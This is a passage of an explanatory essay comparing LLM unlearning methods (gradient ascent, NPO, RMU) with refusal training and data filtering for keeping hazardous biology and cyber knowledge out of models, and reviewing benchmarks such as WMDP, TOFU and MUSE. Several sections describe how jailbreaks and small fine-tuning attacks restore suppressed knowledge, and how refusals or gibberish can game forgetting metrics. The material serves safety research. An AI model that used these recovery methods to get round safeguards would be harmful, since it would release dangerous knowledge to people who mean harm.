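# Comparing LLM unlearning with refusal training and pretraining data filtering

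## Three ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of a language model's answers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns to do this from enormous collections of writing, much of it from the internet, and some of that writing deals with dangerous viruses, network intrusion or toxic chemicals. A model that has learned such material may pass it on to someone who means harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

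Data filtering removes hazardous documents before training starts. Refusal training leaves the documents in and teaches the finished model to decline certain requests. Unlearning edits the finished model so that it behaves as if it lacked the knowledge. This is more ambitious than the other two methods, which are simple ideas, and it may not work.

### Where each measure sits in training

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time when the model predicts badly. Bengio and colleagues describe the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean the text. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it acquires its broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Finally,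 developers fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset chosen to change its behaviour in a particular way. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer who finds a problem after pretraining will want to fix it by fine-tuning if possible.

Data filtering is applied at the first stage, pretraining, and is meant to keep the model from ever learning the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a model kept from learning something in pretraining will be much harder to turn to harmful use later. The work came partly from EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open models. Its blog post on the paper explains that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is not much use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a question. However, filtering has to happen before the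 expensive training begins, so people who only use or adapt a model have no say in it.

Refusal training comes after pretraining and changes what the model says without removing the knowledge. In a typical example from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write questions from papers on hazardous topics, then fine-tuned a model to prefer one of 80 stock refusals over the correct answer. For harmless questions they reversed the preference, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. The known weakness of refusal training is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway.

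Unlearning also takes place after pretraining, but it aims to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. If it works, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge because the model no longer has it. Unlearning uses a forget set, which is text covering the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text covering knowledge it should keep, often from a closely related field. Most methods degrade the model's performance on the forget set while keeping its behaviour on the retain set steady.

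Unlearning is older than its use for safety. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the demand to privacy law and copyright, where someone wants particular records removed and the ideal result is the model that training without those records would have produced. In those cases, the forget set is a complete list of what to remove. Nobody can collect every sentence that bears on making a virus more transmissible, so a forget set for hazardous knowledge is only a sample, and the method has to generalise from the papers in it to the field they come from.

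In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled the forget and retain sets that much of this research uses. Their biology forget set consists of research papers on the topics of concern, and the matching retain set consists of general biology papers, which they screened by keyword to remove those topics. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub, had a language model rate how much real technical help each passage gave with attacks, and kept those that scored at least nine out of ten. In their experiments, they used ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the matched retain sets, because their unlearning method, RMU (which pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random vector), worked better when the retain text looked nothing like the forget text. This choice had a drawback, which appears in the virology results below.

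### The tests: WMDP and MMLU

To know whether any of these methods worked, researchers need to measure a model's hazardous knowledge, but a public test on how to build a biological weapon would help people who want to build one. Companies run sensitive tests privately, though outsiders cannot use them to compare methods.

Li and colleagues therefore built a proxy, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the whole set cost more than $200,000. The questions cover topics close to a real hazard, such as its precursors or components, but not the hazard itself. For instance, research on making existing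 pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones, so a model that has lost knowledge of that research should also have lost much of its knowledge of how to develop new pathogens.

There is some evidence that the proxy tracks actual hazardous knowledge. While the questions were being written, experts flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept these as a private test and found that Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. The check is appropriate, but it covers only one model and a small set of questions.

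The multiple-choice format causes more trouble because a model can get questions right without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A score of 40% might therefore reflect some knowledge of biology, or only familiarity with how people write exam answers. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could get right from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a second version, with 1,076 questions, that scores each answer separately so that the model cannot compare the options.

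A high score on WMDP does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may answer the questions correctly and still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Researchers also check whether a safeguard damages a model's general ability, usually with MMLU, because it is easy to remove knowledge of virology by removing all other knowledge too. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. The test has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Chance is again 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. A good safeguard should lower a model's WMDP score towards 25% and leave its MMLU score unchanged.

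However, an average over MMLU's 57 subjects can obscure large losses in individual ones. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, roughly the level of guessing. College biology lost about five points. Some of the virology loss may be unavoidable, since the subject overlaps with what the method was supposed to remove, but a medical student using the model would notice. O'Brien and colleagues address this by reporting MMLU results for 53 subjects with no close tie to biology separately from those for high-school and college biology.

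The unlearning results mostly leave out chemistry. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they doubted that unlearning chemistry was worth the loss of general ability. Cybersecurity gets less attention than biology because Zephyr-7B scores only 44% on it before unlearning, which leaves less room to see an effect. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), an unlearning paper, still pairs WMDP with MMLU and still tests Zephyr-7B. Much of the evidence in this field is about this one small and now fairly old model.

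### A model behind an API and a model anyone can download

How effective a safeguard is depends on who holds the model's weights. Many companies keep the weights and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API). The company can then monitor traffic, put separate filters on requests and answers, and change the model quickly if something goes wrong. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it by fine-tuning.

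Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about enhancing viruses, then releases it both through an API and as downloadable weights. A person who asks such a question through the API gets a refusal. They may try twenty rephrasings, but the developer can see the attempts, block any harmful answer the model still gives and close the account, so the refusal doesn't have to work alone.

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it without the developer knowing. Łucki and colleagues measured how well refusal training withstands this. Their refusal-trained Zephyr-7B scored 27.9% on the WMDP biology questions, against 64.4% for the unprotected model. After they fine-tuned it on ten samples from the retain set, which is text chosen because it does not contain the tested knowledge, its score rose to 57.0%. Its general ability fell by less than two points. Ten harmless passages could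 not have taught the model that much about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have already been in the weights.

API access is still not safe. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers who get ten attempts bypass safeguards about half the time. But the developer of a closed model controls which version it serves, and Li and colleagues use this point to defend RMU. If a company lets customers fine-tune a model through its API, it can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before serving the result. Li and colleagues say that RMU was not designed for fine-tuning after unlearning, and when they tried it on a related model, performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. A company can also serve the unlearned model to the public and the full one to vetted virologists or security professionals, which is impossible once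 anyone can download both.

Developers lose these options when they release a model's weights openly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that they cannot revise training-time decisions after release, and warns against applying evaluation practices designed for closed models to open ones. The warning matters more as open models improve. The Second Key Update put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the gap is about three months on average.

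### What a new method has to beat

The original argument for unlearning was that refusal training fails to jailbreaks, fine-tuning can restore the knowledge that filtering left out, and unlearning avoids the jailbreak problem for any model whose weights stay private. This argument is reasonable, but it needs support from an experiment that includes the simpler measures.

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three other unlearning methods, two of which they had to adapt from image classification, but not with refusal training. RMU clearly did best. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 31.2%, while the best of the other methods lowered it only to 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score more. But a developer's usual alternative to RMU is refusal training, which most developers do anyway.

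Łucki and colleagues supplied the missing row later in 2024. Before any attack, their refusal-trained model scored 27.9% on WMDP biology and RMU scored 29.9%. I would read nothing into the two points, since the

 two teams' figures for RMU on Zephyr-7B already differ by more than one. RMU did keep more general ability, with 57.1% on MMLU against 49.7% for refusal training, and that is a real advantage. On the headline measure, though, a method built to remove knowledge and a method that openly leaves it in place looked the same. Li and colleagues had reasoned that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge. The refusal-trained model is a counterexample, even though the scoring tries to guard against this by taking whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable, whether or not it would have refused in conversation.

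So the comparison has to cover more than the score on an undisturbed model, and it has to hold other conditions fixed. Separate papers rarely use the same models or attacks. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology, while Zephyr-7B starts at about 64%, so a fall to near chance is a smaller drop for their models than for Zephyr-7B. The attacks differ even more. Łucki and colleagues could undo most of a safeguard with ten samples, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on some 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), so surviving the first attack doesn't show that a method would survive the second.

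An unlearning method has proved useful only if it beats refusal training and filtering on the same starting material, questions and attacks, without doing too much damage to the model's other abilities. For an API model, it might be enough to resist jailbreaks better than refusal training does. For an open-weight model, the method has to withstand fine-tuning, and filtering is harder to beat on that test. The comparison between unlearning and filtering was still largely undone in 2025, when EleutherAI listed it as a promising direction for future work.

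## The standard: a model retrained without the data

To compare unlearning with refusal training and data filtering, researchers need a definition of complete success. In the WMDP results above, it means a score near 25%. Privacy and copyright research uses a stricter standard, which is to match the reference model, the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Hardly anyone has a reference model for a large language model, and the measures researchers use instead can rank a model that refuses above the reference model.

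### Exact and approximate unlearning

Call the training data D, the forget set F, and everything else in the data R. Training involves chance, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on the same data give different models. Write T(R) for the model that a run on R happens to produce, and U for the model a developer gets by training on all of D and then unlearning F. Unlearning is exact if U and T(R) have the same probability distribution. That is, for every set S of possible models,

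Pr[U ∈ S] = Pr[T(R) ∈ S].

Someone handed one model from each procedure could not tell which was which, even by reading the weights.

This is out of reach for large models in practice. Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie within a stated distance τ of each other:

Dist(U, T(R)) ≤ τ.

The distance may compare weights, or it may compare the answers the models give to some set of prompts. A common version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. It requires, for every S,

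Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[T(R) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same with U and T(R) exchanged. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning again, and larger values tolerate more difference.

Neither definition requires the model to fail at anything. If a fact in F also appears in R, the reference model may well answer questions about it correctly, and in that case a properly unlearned model should too.

### Why large models rarely have a reference

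Retraining a model without the data is expensive, and unlearning was meant to avoid that expense. For hazardous knowledge, a bigger budget would not be enough, because the available forget sets are only samples and nobody has F, the complete set of data to remove.

A developer can delete a particular paper from a dataset before training. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is not an item in a dataset, because a model can put it together from many documents, most of them harmless. Similarly, the paper notes that an image model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. So somebody has to decide what counts as hazardous, and two sensible developers might decide differently. A rule against help with bombs, for example, could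 cover only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

Removing even a single fact from a model is difficult because other facts may imply it. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The model still contains the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in the capital of France, which together imply the deleted fact. The developer could remove those too, but the addresses of the French ministries also point to Paris, and there is no obvious place to stop. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it cannot be derived from the model's remaining facts using a given set of inference rules. Ideally, the method removes as few other facts as possible. If the fact is gone but still derivable, the unlearning is superficial.

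This definition works for a small database with a known set of rules. For WMDP's subjects, it explains the problem but doesn't provide a test, because nobody has a list of the inferences a competent biologist would use to get from textbooks to a dangerous method. Benchmarks with more clearly defined subjects have a related gap. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), two of the most popular, TOFU and MUSE, don't test whether a model can reconstruct the target from related knowledge.

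The simplest methods may also be unable to reach the reference, even with a perfect list. Developers train modern models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on that set, and negative preference optimization (NPO), a bounded variant. For a simple linear model with more parameters than it needs, they proved that two copies trained on the same data in different orders diverge exponentially fast under gradient ascent. After enough steps, at most one copy can be close to the reference.

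They then looked for the same effect in Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model on four datasets in sequence, placing the forget set first, second, third or last, and then ran identical unlearning on each resulting model. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, differed by over 20% between orderings. Models trained on the forget set last generally forgot it most slowly. The argument counts against plain gradient ascent, but it does not extend to methods that also train on retain data, such as RMU, so whether RMU could do better remains open.

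### Whether "unlearning" is the right word

Removing hazardous knowledge is perhaps not unlearning if there is no list of the data to remove and no model retrained without that data to serve as a reference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) take this view in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on what they regard as overuse of the term "unlearning".

They start from the classical meaning of unlearning, in which a precise forget set defines the target and a model retrained without that set is the baseline. They also hold that much work on language models uses "unlearning" for something else. Gradient ascent and NPO make certain outputs less likely, which they call suppression. Methods such as RMU scramble the model's internal activations on certain topics, which they call obfuscation. Training a model to say "I don't know" is refusal. The goal of each method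 is set by a policy about what the model should do, and none guarantees a match with the retrained model.

Different goals need different baselines, but giving them the same name encourages researchers to use the same tests. The easiest test is an output-failure metric, which measures whether the model fails to give the expected answer. A method built to block answers will do well on this metric regardless of what remains in the weights.

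Finally, they argue that the influence of training data extends beyond the answers it contains. Suppose a company trains its model on mathematical reasoning copied without permission from a competitor's model, and later has to make its own model unlearn that data. The model may refuse every question in the copied set and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. A model retrained without the set would lack that improvement, so by the definition the refusing model has unlearned very little. They conclude that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only for approximate equivalence to retraining, use different terms for the other goals, and report a reference model or a stated substitute whenever they claim to have removed the influence of data.

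*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that matched a retrained model. It also concluded that the popular benchmarks measure whether knowledge is suppressed and cannot certify that it has been removed.

A developer worried about biological weapons may not care whether the model matches one retrained without the data. They want nobody to get the knowledge out of the model, and a method that achieved this would succeed even without a match. Matching the retrained model perfectly would not be enough if the developer had left a few dangerous papers off the list of data to remove. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression, similarly argues that data protection law may demand removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may only require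 control of the outputs. Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is often enough when the only aim is to control the outputs, but deny that it is enough when the safeguard has to survive later changes to the model. Shankar and colleagues go further and list hazardous knowledge among the threats that call for true forgetting, since the people trying to extract it may have full access to the weights.

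The safety developer's reply seems right about the goal, and it may be enough for a model behind an API, because one can test directly whether prompts recover the knowledge. It is weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone with enough text and fine-tuning can teach virology even to a model that never knew any, so it is never strictly true that the knowledge cannot be recovered. It is more useful to measure how much easier it is to recover the knowledge than to teach it to a model that never had it. The developer therefore still needs the retrained model as an experimental control, even if matching it is not the goal.

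### What the four main benchmarks compare against

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, so no model could have been trained on them in pretraining. They fine-tuned a model on all 200 and then asked unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Producing it takes little compute because only a short fine-tuning run has to be repeated.

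The comparison uses the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, this is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length. A model that retains information about the author has a low ratio. Maini and colleagues compare the ratios of the unlearned model and the reference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They call the test's p-value the forget quality. A high value means the test doesn't detect a difference between the two models on these questions.

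The test gives sensible results at both ends of its scale. Reference models trained on different shares of the authors gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with one another, while a model trained on all the data gave about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ against a reference trained without the tenth to be forgotten. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when forgetting two authors. Some scored well when forgetting more authors, but by then the models were unusable. Maini and colleagues also noted that a model that produces gibberish gives similar tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never learned the answers. They relied on a separate utility score, measured on other questions, to catch such models.

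Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text. They chose BBC articles that appeared after the release of their base model, and the Harry Potter books, which a second base model had not seen in pretraining. As in TOFU, they fine-tuned one model on everything and a reference on the retain set alone. Privacy leakage is the one of MUSE's six criteria most closely tied to the reference. An attacker tries to distinguish the forgotten text from similar text the model never saw, by how predictable the model finds each. The score measures how far the attacker's success differs from its success against the reference, so zero is ideal and scores further from zero in either direction are worse. NPO with training on the retain set scored 105.8 on the news articles because it made the forgotten text so improbable that it stood out. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 on the same articles for a method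 that edits the weights in one step.

Both references show only what a model looks like without a brief, late round of fine-tuning. This limits their relevance to WMDP, because a model picks up virology throughout pretraining, from thousands of documents that also teach it other things. The use of invented people has spread anyway. *FAME* (2025) uses fictional actors in five languages, and *PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses invented people for models that handle images as well as text.

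RWKU and WMDP test knowledge that models already have, and neither has a reference model. *RWKU* (2024) uses 13,131 probes, more than half of them adversarial, to test what a model knows about 200 famous people chosen from Wikipedia. Another 11,379 probes check for damage to neighbouring knowledge. RWKU is therefore a demanding test of suppression, but famous people appear throughout a pretraining corpus, and no one has trained a matching model without the text about them.

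WMDP uses 25%, the score expected from guessing, in place of a retrained reference model. *TULIP* (2026), for instance, compares its TOFU results with a model trained only on retained data, but its WMDP results with 25%. A model that had never read the hazardous papers need not score 25%. It would know general biology, which must help with some of the questions, and it could exploit flaws in the test, such as the longest option tending to be correct. The right target is probably somewhat higher, but nobody knows by how much without a reference model.

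Researchers don't always use a retrained model for comparison, even when one is available. Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that run TOFU without the retrained model and check only whether the answers are gone. *Distinguishable Deletion* reports MUSE results for copied text, answers about the forgotten material, and utility, but not for privacy leakage.

### How a refusal can beat the ideal model

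One of MUSE's news questions asks what position the MP Stuart McDonald has been appointed to. The stored answer is "The SNP's new treasurer" (the SNP is the Scottish National Party). MUSE scores a model's answer with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that it shares with the stored answer in the same order. Lower scores are better on material the model is supposed to have forgotten.

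Three hypothetical models answer the question. The original model, which was trained on the article, gives the stored answer and scores 100. The reference model was trained without the article but has learned which party McDonald belongs to, and it answers "The SNP's new spokesman". Three of the four words match, so it scores 75. The third model was also trained on the article, but it has learned to reply "I can't help with that" to anything on the subject. Its reply shares no words with the stored answer, so it scores 0. If lower scores are better, the third model beats the reference, although its weights still contain the article.

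The three answers are made up, but the measured averages follow the same pattern. Lee and colleagues' original model scored 63.9 on the news questions and 59.4 on the Harry Potter questions, while the reference model scored 33.1 and 28.9. Gradient ascent and NPO, without any training on the retain set, scored 0.0 on both sets of questions, and Lee and colleagues counted this as meeting the criterion. Similarly, in TOFU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 on ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect match, before any fine-tuning on the invented authors, because plausible answers to the same question share words.

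In the MUSE experiment, the two methods that scored zero on forgotten material also scored zero on the material they were supposed to keep, so they had destroyed the model's utility. A model that refused only on the forgotten topic would keep its utility and pass the check on retained material too. It would probably fail the privacy test, which compares the attacker's success with that on the reference model, because learning to decline questions need not make the article's text any less predictable. The privacy test is therefore the most likely of these measures to detect this kind of selective refusal.

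### Matching the reference on chosen answers

The usefulness of a retrained model as a reference depends on how it is compared with the unlearned model. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined TOFU's forget quality, which compares the two models, but only on a fixed set of answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the TOFU authors, removed 1%, 5% or 10% of them with five methods, and trained matching reference models from three random seeds.

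They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is perfect. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the data, forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03. But the model still reproduced answers about an author it was meant to forget word for word, including his parents' occupations. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the calculation with the original wording, the same model's forget quality dropped to −31.05, a decrease of 26 orders of magnitude in the p-value.

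Though this improvement was misleading, a value of −5.03 is a p-value of about one in 100,000, so anyone applying the usual threshold would still have concluded that the two models differed. Inverted hinge loss, another of the five methods, gave a more worrying result on the 10% forget set. It came close to the best possible forget quality and kept its utility, but when asked what one forgotten author's father did for a living, the model repeated the word "the" over and over. Maini and colleagues had described this loophole, but here the utility score no longer closes it, because the utility questions don't cover the forgotten authors.

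Cho and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of answers instead. To compute their measure, FADE, they generate 100 answers to each question from each model. For a given answer, let p be its probability under the reference and q its probability under the unlearned model. FADE is the average of log(p/q) over the reference's answers plus the average of log(q/p) over the unlearned model's answers. It is zero if the distributions are identical. Two references trained from different seeds also differ slightly, so the realistic target is the distance between them.

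None of the five methods got near that target. NPO and a preference-based method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" levelled off well short of it, while gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, moved further away as unlearning continued. The individual answers help explain why. When asked about the same author's father, the reference models guessed that he was a videographer, a dermatologist in Taipei or a massage therapist. Those trained from different seeds tended to give the same guesses relatively high probability. The unlearned models gave those guesses very low probability and produced repetition, gibberish or refusals.

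A model that really lacks a fact tends to make a confident, wrong guess, and current unlearning methods do not imitate that. FADE penalises refusals heavily because the retrained reference model would hardly ever refuse. But a developer who wants to keep people from learning about dangerous viruses may much prefer a refusal to a plausible guess. FADE is a good test of whether unlearning meets its definition, on one 8-billion-parameter model and some invented authors, but a poor test of whether a model is safe.

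### A pair of pretrained models as the reference

When researchers don't have a model retrained without the data, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating clearly what it stands in for. They suggest repeating only the training stage that introduced the data, running a smaller retraining study, or using the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the data. TOFU and MUSE use the first option. The first and third options are of little use for hazardous biology, which is scattered throughout the pretraining text.

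Data filtering gets around this by turning a policy about hazardous knowledge into a definite list of documents to remove, which serves as F. A developer trains two models with the same design and settings, one on the whole pretraining corpus and one on only the documents that pass the filter. The filtered model is T(R). Researchers can then apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without filtering, which makes this comparison possible at a modest scale.

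In an invented example, the unfiltered model scores 50% on WMDP biology, the filtered model 33%, and the unfiltered model after unlearning 26%. The unlearned model is seven points below the filtered one, which suggests that unlearning is also spoiling answers that a model with an ordinary knowledge of biology would get right. Comparing its score only with the 25% expected from guessing would make the unlearning look almost perfect. The researchers could then fine-tune the unlearned and filtered models on the same hazardous text. If the unlearned model got back to 50% after a tenth of the training that the filtered model needed, the knowledge was probably still in the model after unlearning. Without the filtered model, the researchers would have no baseline for judging how fast the recovery was.

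A filtered model is an imperfect substitute. Any filter misses some documents, so the reference model will contain a little of the knowledge it is supposed to lack. The filter also discards harmless documents, and if an unlearned model retains their contents, unlearning will seem to have removed too little. Unlearning methods usually work from a separate forget set, such as WMDP's collection of biology papers, rather than the documents the filter removed. Comparing one model of each kind also doesn't show how much two filtered models would differ by chance. Cho and colleagues could measure this only because their training runs were short.

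Because the standard is a model retrained without the data, filtering is both an alternative to unlearning and the benchmark for it. By the formal definition, unlearning can at best match filtering. It can do better only on criteria the definition ignores, such as cost, or performance on a safety test where a model scores better by being worse at virology than one never trained on it.

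## How gradient ascent, NPO and RMU work

An unlearning method starts with a model already trained on the hazardous documents, so its designer has to express forgetting as a loss function, a number that further training minimizes. Gradient ascent and NPO use a loss based on the probabilities the model assigns to words. RMU bases its loss on the model's internal activations and damages the model in a different way.

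### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Ordinary training minimises the prediction loss, −log p(y|x), averaged over the training examples. Gradient ascent removes the minus sign and averages over the forget set F:

L_GA = average over F of log p(y|x).

The developer then trains as usual. At each step, the training program takes a batch of forget text, calculates how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. A lower loss now means a lower probability for the hazardous text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed this as a privacy measure and found that larger models could forget chosen passages with little or no loss of general ability. Removing the passages in sequence worked better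 than removing them all at once. However, a few private passages contain much less to forget than the dangerous parts of virology.

The loss has no lower limit. In natural logarithms, log p is −0.7 when p is one half, −4.6 when p is one in a hundred and −13.8 when p is one in a million. At one in a million, the model will practically never produce the text, but training can still lower the loss by making the text even less likely. Going from one in a million to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lowers the loss by another 216, more than fifty times the reduction from one half to one in a hundred.

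Gradient ascent also takes larger training steps as the model forgets the text. A model computes a score for each possible next word and converts the scores to probabilities. If a word has probability p, training pushes its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. In ordinary training p rises towards 1, so the push fades as the model learns. Under gradient ascent p falls towards 0, so the push grows, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01, even though lowering p further is no longer useful by then.

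These updates affect more than the forget set because the model uses the same weights for everything else it writes. Most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, and plain gradient ascent makes those less likely too. Qiu and colleagues give this as one reason simple methods harm general ability, and describe later methods that select or weight the words that carry the target knowledge.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent can cause what they call catastrophic collapse. When they used it to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality, TOFU's measure of similarity to the retrained model, rose briefly and then fell too. When they removed only 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step. A developer could stop training at the peak, but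 Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicts when it occurs.

The usual repair is gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set R:

L_GD = L_GA − λ · (average over R of log p(y|x)).

The number λ sets how much the retain term counts. Adding this term helps, but the forget term has no lower bound and can still outweigh it. Suppose λ is 1 and a run lowers the forget term from −5 to −50 while the prediction loss on the retain set rises from 2 to 10. The total falls by 37, so by the training objective the model has improved. But the typical probability of the correct next word in retained text has fallen from about one in seven to one in 22,000, which makes the model useless.

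Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, measured damage of this kind with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on retain text. They used Wikipedia articles to try to remove biology in general from Zephyr-7B, then computed perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, on ordinary web text. Perplexity rose from 7.90 to 2.13 billion. Guessing uniformly among Zephyr's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 32,000, so the model was giving minute probabilities to tokens that actually occurred. Perplexity is sensitive to extreme failures, and a minority of passages may account for much of the increase. MMLU alone would not have revealed the problem, because Doshi and Stickland had selected models that kept more than 50% on it. RMU raised perplexity only to 10.3 on the same task.

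Gradient ascent does not reverse the original training, because the result also depends on the order of that training. Shankar and colleagues warn that gradient ascent and NPO may redistribute probability without removing the underlying knowledge.

### NPO: the same gradient with a fading weight

Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chat models. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues treated each forget-set answer as a rejected answer with no preferred answer to pair it with, so they dropped the preferred answer's term from the formula.

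Let p₀(y|x) be the probability under the original model, which stays frozen throughout, and let r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x). The ratio r starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · average over F of log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r goes to zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. (Papers on NPO call the frozen original the "reference model". It is not the model retrained without the forget set.)

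The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient for each example, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1 and W is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, an answer that has become ten times less likely has a weight of 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The weight depends strongly on β:

| Probability of the forget answer compared with the original | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
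|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One ten-billionth | 0.0000000002 | 0.18 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks because y is a whole answer, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes about a third as likely, the answer becomes roughly ten billion times less likely. A small β lets unlearning continue longer before the weight fades. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

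Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows the drift for a simple classifier with at least as many parameters as forget examples, when those examples overlap little. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO, it grows with the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 might therefore double the distance under NPO, while gradient ascent would multiply it by 100. NPO's bounded loss doesn't limit how far the model can eventually drift, but the drift takes much longer.

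On TOFU, only NPO-based methods reached a forget quality above 0.05 when removing 5% of the authors, and only NPO with a retain term did so at 10% while keeping much of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues expected more weight on the retain set to improve utility, but it also improved forget quality, up to a weight of about 2, which surprised them. They guess that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while the forget term changes the facts in it. The resulting model tends to give fluent but wrong answers. These are closer than gibberish to what a retrained model would produce, though NPO still fell well short in Cho and colleagues' test.

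### RMU: changing the activations

Li and colleagues designed RMU to make the activations at one layer of a model useless on hazardous text, without using the probability of the next word. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and each token's activation has 4,096 numbers.

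The developer first makes two copies of the model, one frozen and one to edit, and picks a layer ℓ. A program then draws a random vector with as many entries as the activation and scales it to length 1. This vector, u, stays the same for the whole run. Write h(x) for the edited model's activation at layer ℓ on text x, and h₀(x) for the frozen model's. For each batch of forget text, the program computes

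L_forget = average over F of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²,

where c is a number that sets the length of the target and ‖·‖² is squared distance. For a batch of retain text, it computes
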